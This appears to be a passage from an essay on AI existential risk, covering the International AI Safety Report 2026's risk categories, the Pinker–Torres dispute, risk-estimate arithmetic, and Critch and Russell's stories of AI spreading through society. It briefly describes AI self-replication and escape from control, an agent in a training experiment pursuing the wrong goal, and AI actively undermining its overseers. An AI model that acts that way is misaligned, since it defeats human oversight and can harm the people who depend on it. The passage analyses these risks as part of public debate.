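The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. Self-replication is one of several abilities that could help an AI escape control. An AI worm launched by a criminal would therefore count as malicious use, but the same software would count as a malfunction if it escaped on its own.

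Loss of control does not fit under just one of the report's headings, because its causes include all three kinds. Somebody might deliberately tell an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they had grown attached to it and wanted to free it. Competition might lead developers to cut back on safeguards. But the "more common concern", according to the report, is misalignment, in which an AI's behaviour conflicts with what people intended.

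Many AI specialists fear something much closer to an accident than to an attack. Pinker thinks such an accident would take idiotic designers, but these specialists think ordinary difficulties in training could cause one. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The researchers had rewarded the agent for collecting the coin throughout training, but it had learned to go to the location instead.

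The experts also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer make the important decisions. Passive loss of control can happen without an accident, an attack or an AI escaping.

### Straw men and moving targets

Each side in this argument accuses the other of misrepresentation. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to humanity's existence, accused Pinker of attacking straw men in *Enlightenment Now*. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, Torres (2019) objected to Pinker's word "Robopocalypse" because serious AI experts worry about whether people can keep control of software smarter than they are, not about a robot uprising. Torres also thought it wrong to set optimists against pessimists, since many people who fear extinction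 do so because they expect a wonderful future if humanity survives.

Pinker had also listed Russell among the AI experts who publicly doubted that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, which Russell told Torres was incorrect. Other complaints were about quotations. Pinker quoted the writer Kai Bird as saying that the facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude "that humanity is screwed", but Bird had been writing about nuclear weapons and told Torres he didn't think Armageddon was inevitable. Some of Pinker's admirers agreed with the criticism. One reader who loved two of his earlier books recommended Torres's article in a blog post, *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019).

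Pinker replied within days. He said that Torres had appealed to the authority of like-minded people without answering his arguments, and that he himself had quoted writers such as Bird for their apt phrases, without claiming that they agreed with him. He defended his use of Russell by pointing out that the article he had cited listed reasons for optimism. He then accused Russell and others of playing a trick by imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. He argued that even his food processor has a safety guard, and that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips.

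Torres is right about Russell, since a person can believe both that a danger is real and that people can deal with it. The quotations matter much less, because they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Pinker has a partial defence against the charge of straw men, because writers on risk did describe machines that pursue a single goal to absurd lengths, such as Bostrom's calculating machine. But they meant these stories as simple illustrations of a broader problem.

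His point about safeguards is his best, because a story that leaves out an obvious precaution shows only that people should take that precaution. But people don't always keep the precautions they have. Uber's engineers, for example, had turned off their car's emergency brake.

Sceptics can also complain that people who write about risk change the subject whenever someone refutes them. When grey goo began to look unlikely, they warned about nanotechnology weapons instead, and when those failed to appear, they warned about AI. If there is always another scenario, no evidence can count against the general fear.

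The dates don't support the simplest version of this charge. Joy feared deliberate abuse in 2000, and Bostrom listed grey goo, superintelligence and the misuse of nanotechnology together in 2002, two years before Drexler called grey goo a distraction. A person can reasonably have several fears and give up one of them, but their estimate of the total danger should then fall.

The 2008 survey gives a rough idea of how far. The median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 19%. If the risks are independent, ruling out a nanotechnology accident should reduce that to

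1 − (1 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.005) ≈ 18.6%.

Ruling out nanotechnology weapons as well would reduce the estimate to about 14%. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The sceptics could fairly criticise anyone who stopped worrying about both dangers and still said 19%, unless that person had learned something new about another danger. People have learned a great deal about the danger from AI since 2008.

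It can also be hard to tell whether a fear has been refuted. Pinker treats the year-2000 computer bug as a false alarm because many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no trouble. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres cites a US Senate report that found government and industry had averted a crisis. Pinker's comparison is the right kind of evidence, since it shows what happened where people didn't prepare. But a small business with a few modern computers faced less risk than a bank running on old mainframes, so its lack of trouble is weak evidence of what would have happened to an unprepared bank.

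### What the accident picture gets right

A replicator spreads the same way whether someone released it on purpose or it escaped. So the same detectors, patches and treatments could help in both cases, although an attacker might design the replicator to evade them. People can also cause harm without meaning to, as the mousepox researchers discovered, so catching people who intend harm would not be enough.

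Building weapons deliberately can also make accidents more likely. Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear power. Engineers can build reactors that have no chance of destroying the planet, but the same knowledge led to an arms race that put large numbers of missiles on hair-trigger alert and created a risk of accidental war. If states built replicators as weapons, they would have to test and store them, and might not be able to use the safest designs. A government might make its weapons slightly unreliable on purpose, because an enemy may take a threat more seriously if nobody fully controls it. Bostrom assumed responsible engineering when he gave grey goo a low ranking, and he accepted that an arms race might not allow it.

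Comparing AI to a virus or grey goo can make AI seem more dangerous than it is. A germ can get what it needs to multiply from almost any body it can infect, and the grey goo in stories can get it from any plant. An AI model needs suitable chips, which people own and can switch off.

The same comparison can also make AI seem less dangerous. A virus can't work out why the last treatment succeeded, or persuade a doctor to leave it alone. People also don't seek out a virus, whereas around a billion people use AI because they find it helpful. Companies make as many copies as they can sell, so a system could spread worldwide without copying itself.

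Critch and Russell tell a story in which a company tests a chatbot that helps people talk about stress, and almost everyone who tries it is glad they did. The company releases it free, and soon more than half of people in their twenties are using it. The chatbot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. In the tests, each person heard this alone. Now many more copies are giving the same advice, so whole groups of friends hear it at once, and many of them encourage each other to leave their jobs or colleges.

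In another of their stories, companies automate their management one by one because those that are slow to do so go out of business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until people depend on them for basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut them down. Quarantine, the natural defence against a germ, would not help because people installed every copy themselves and nothing escaped.
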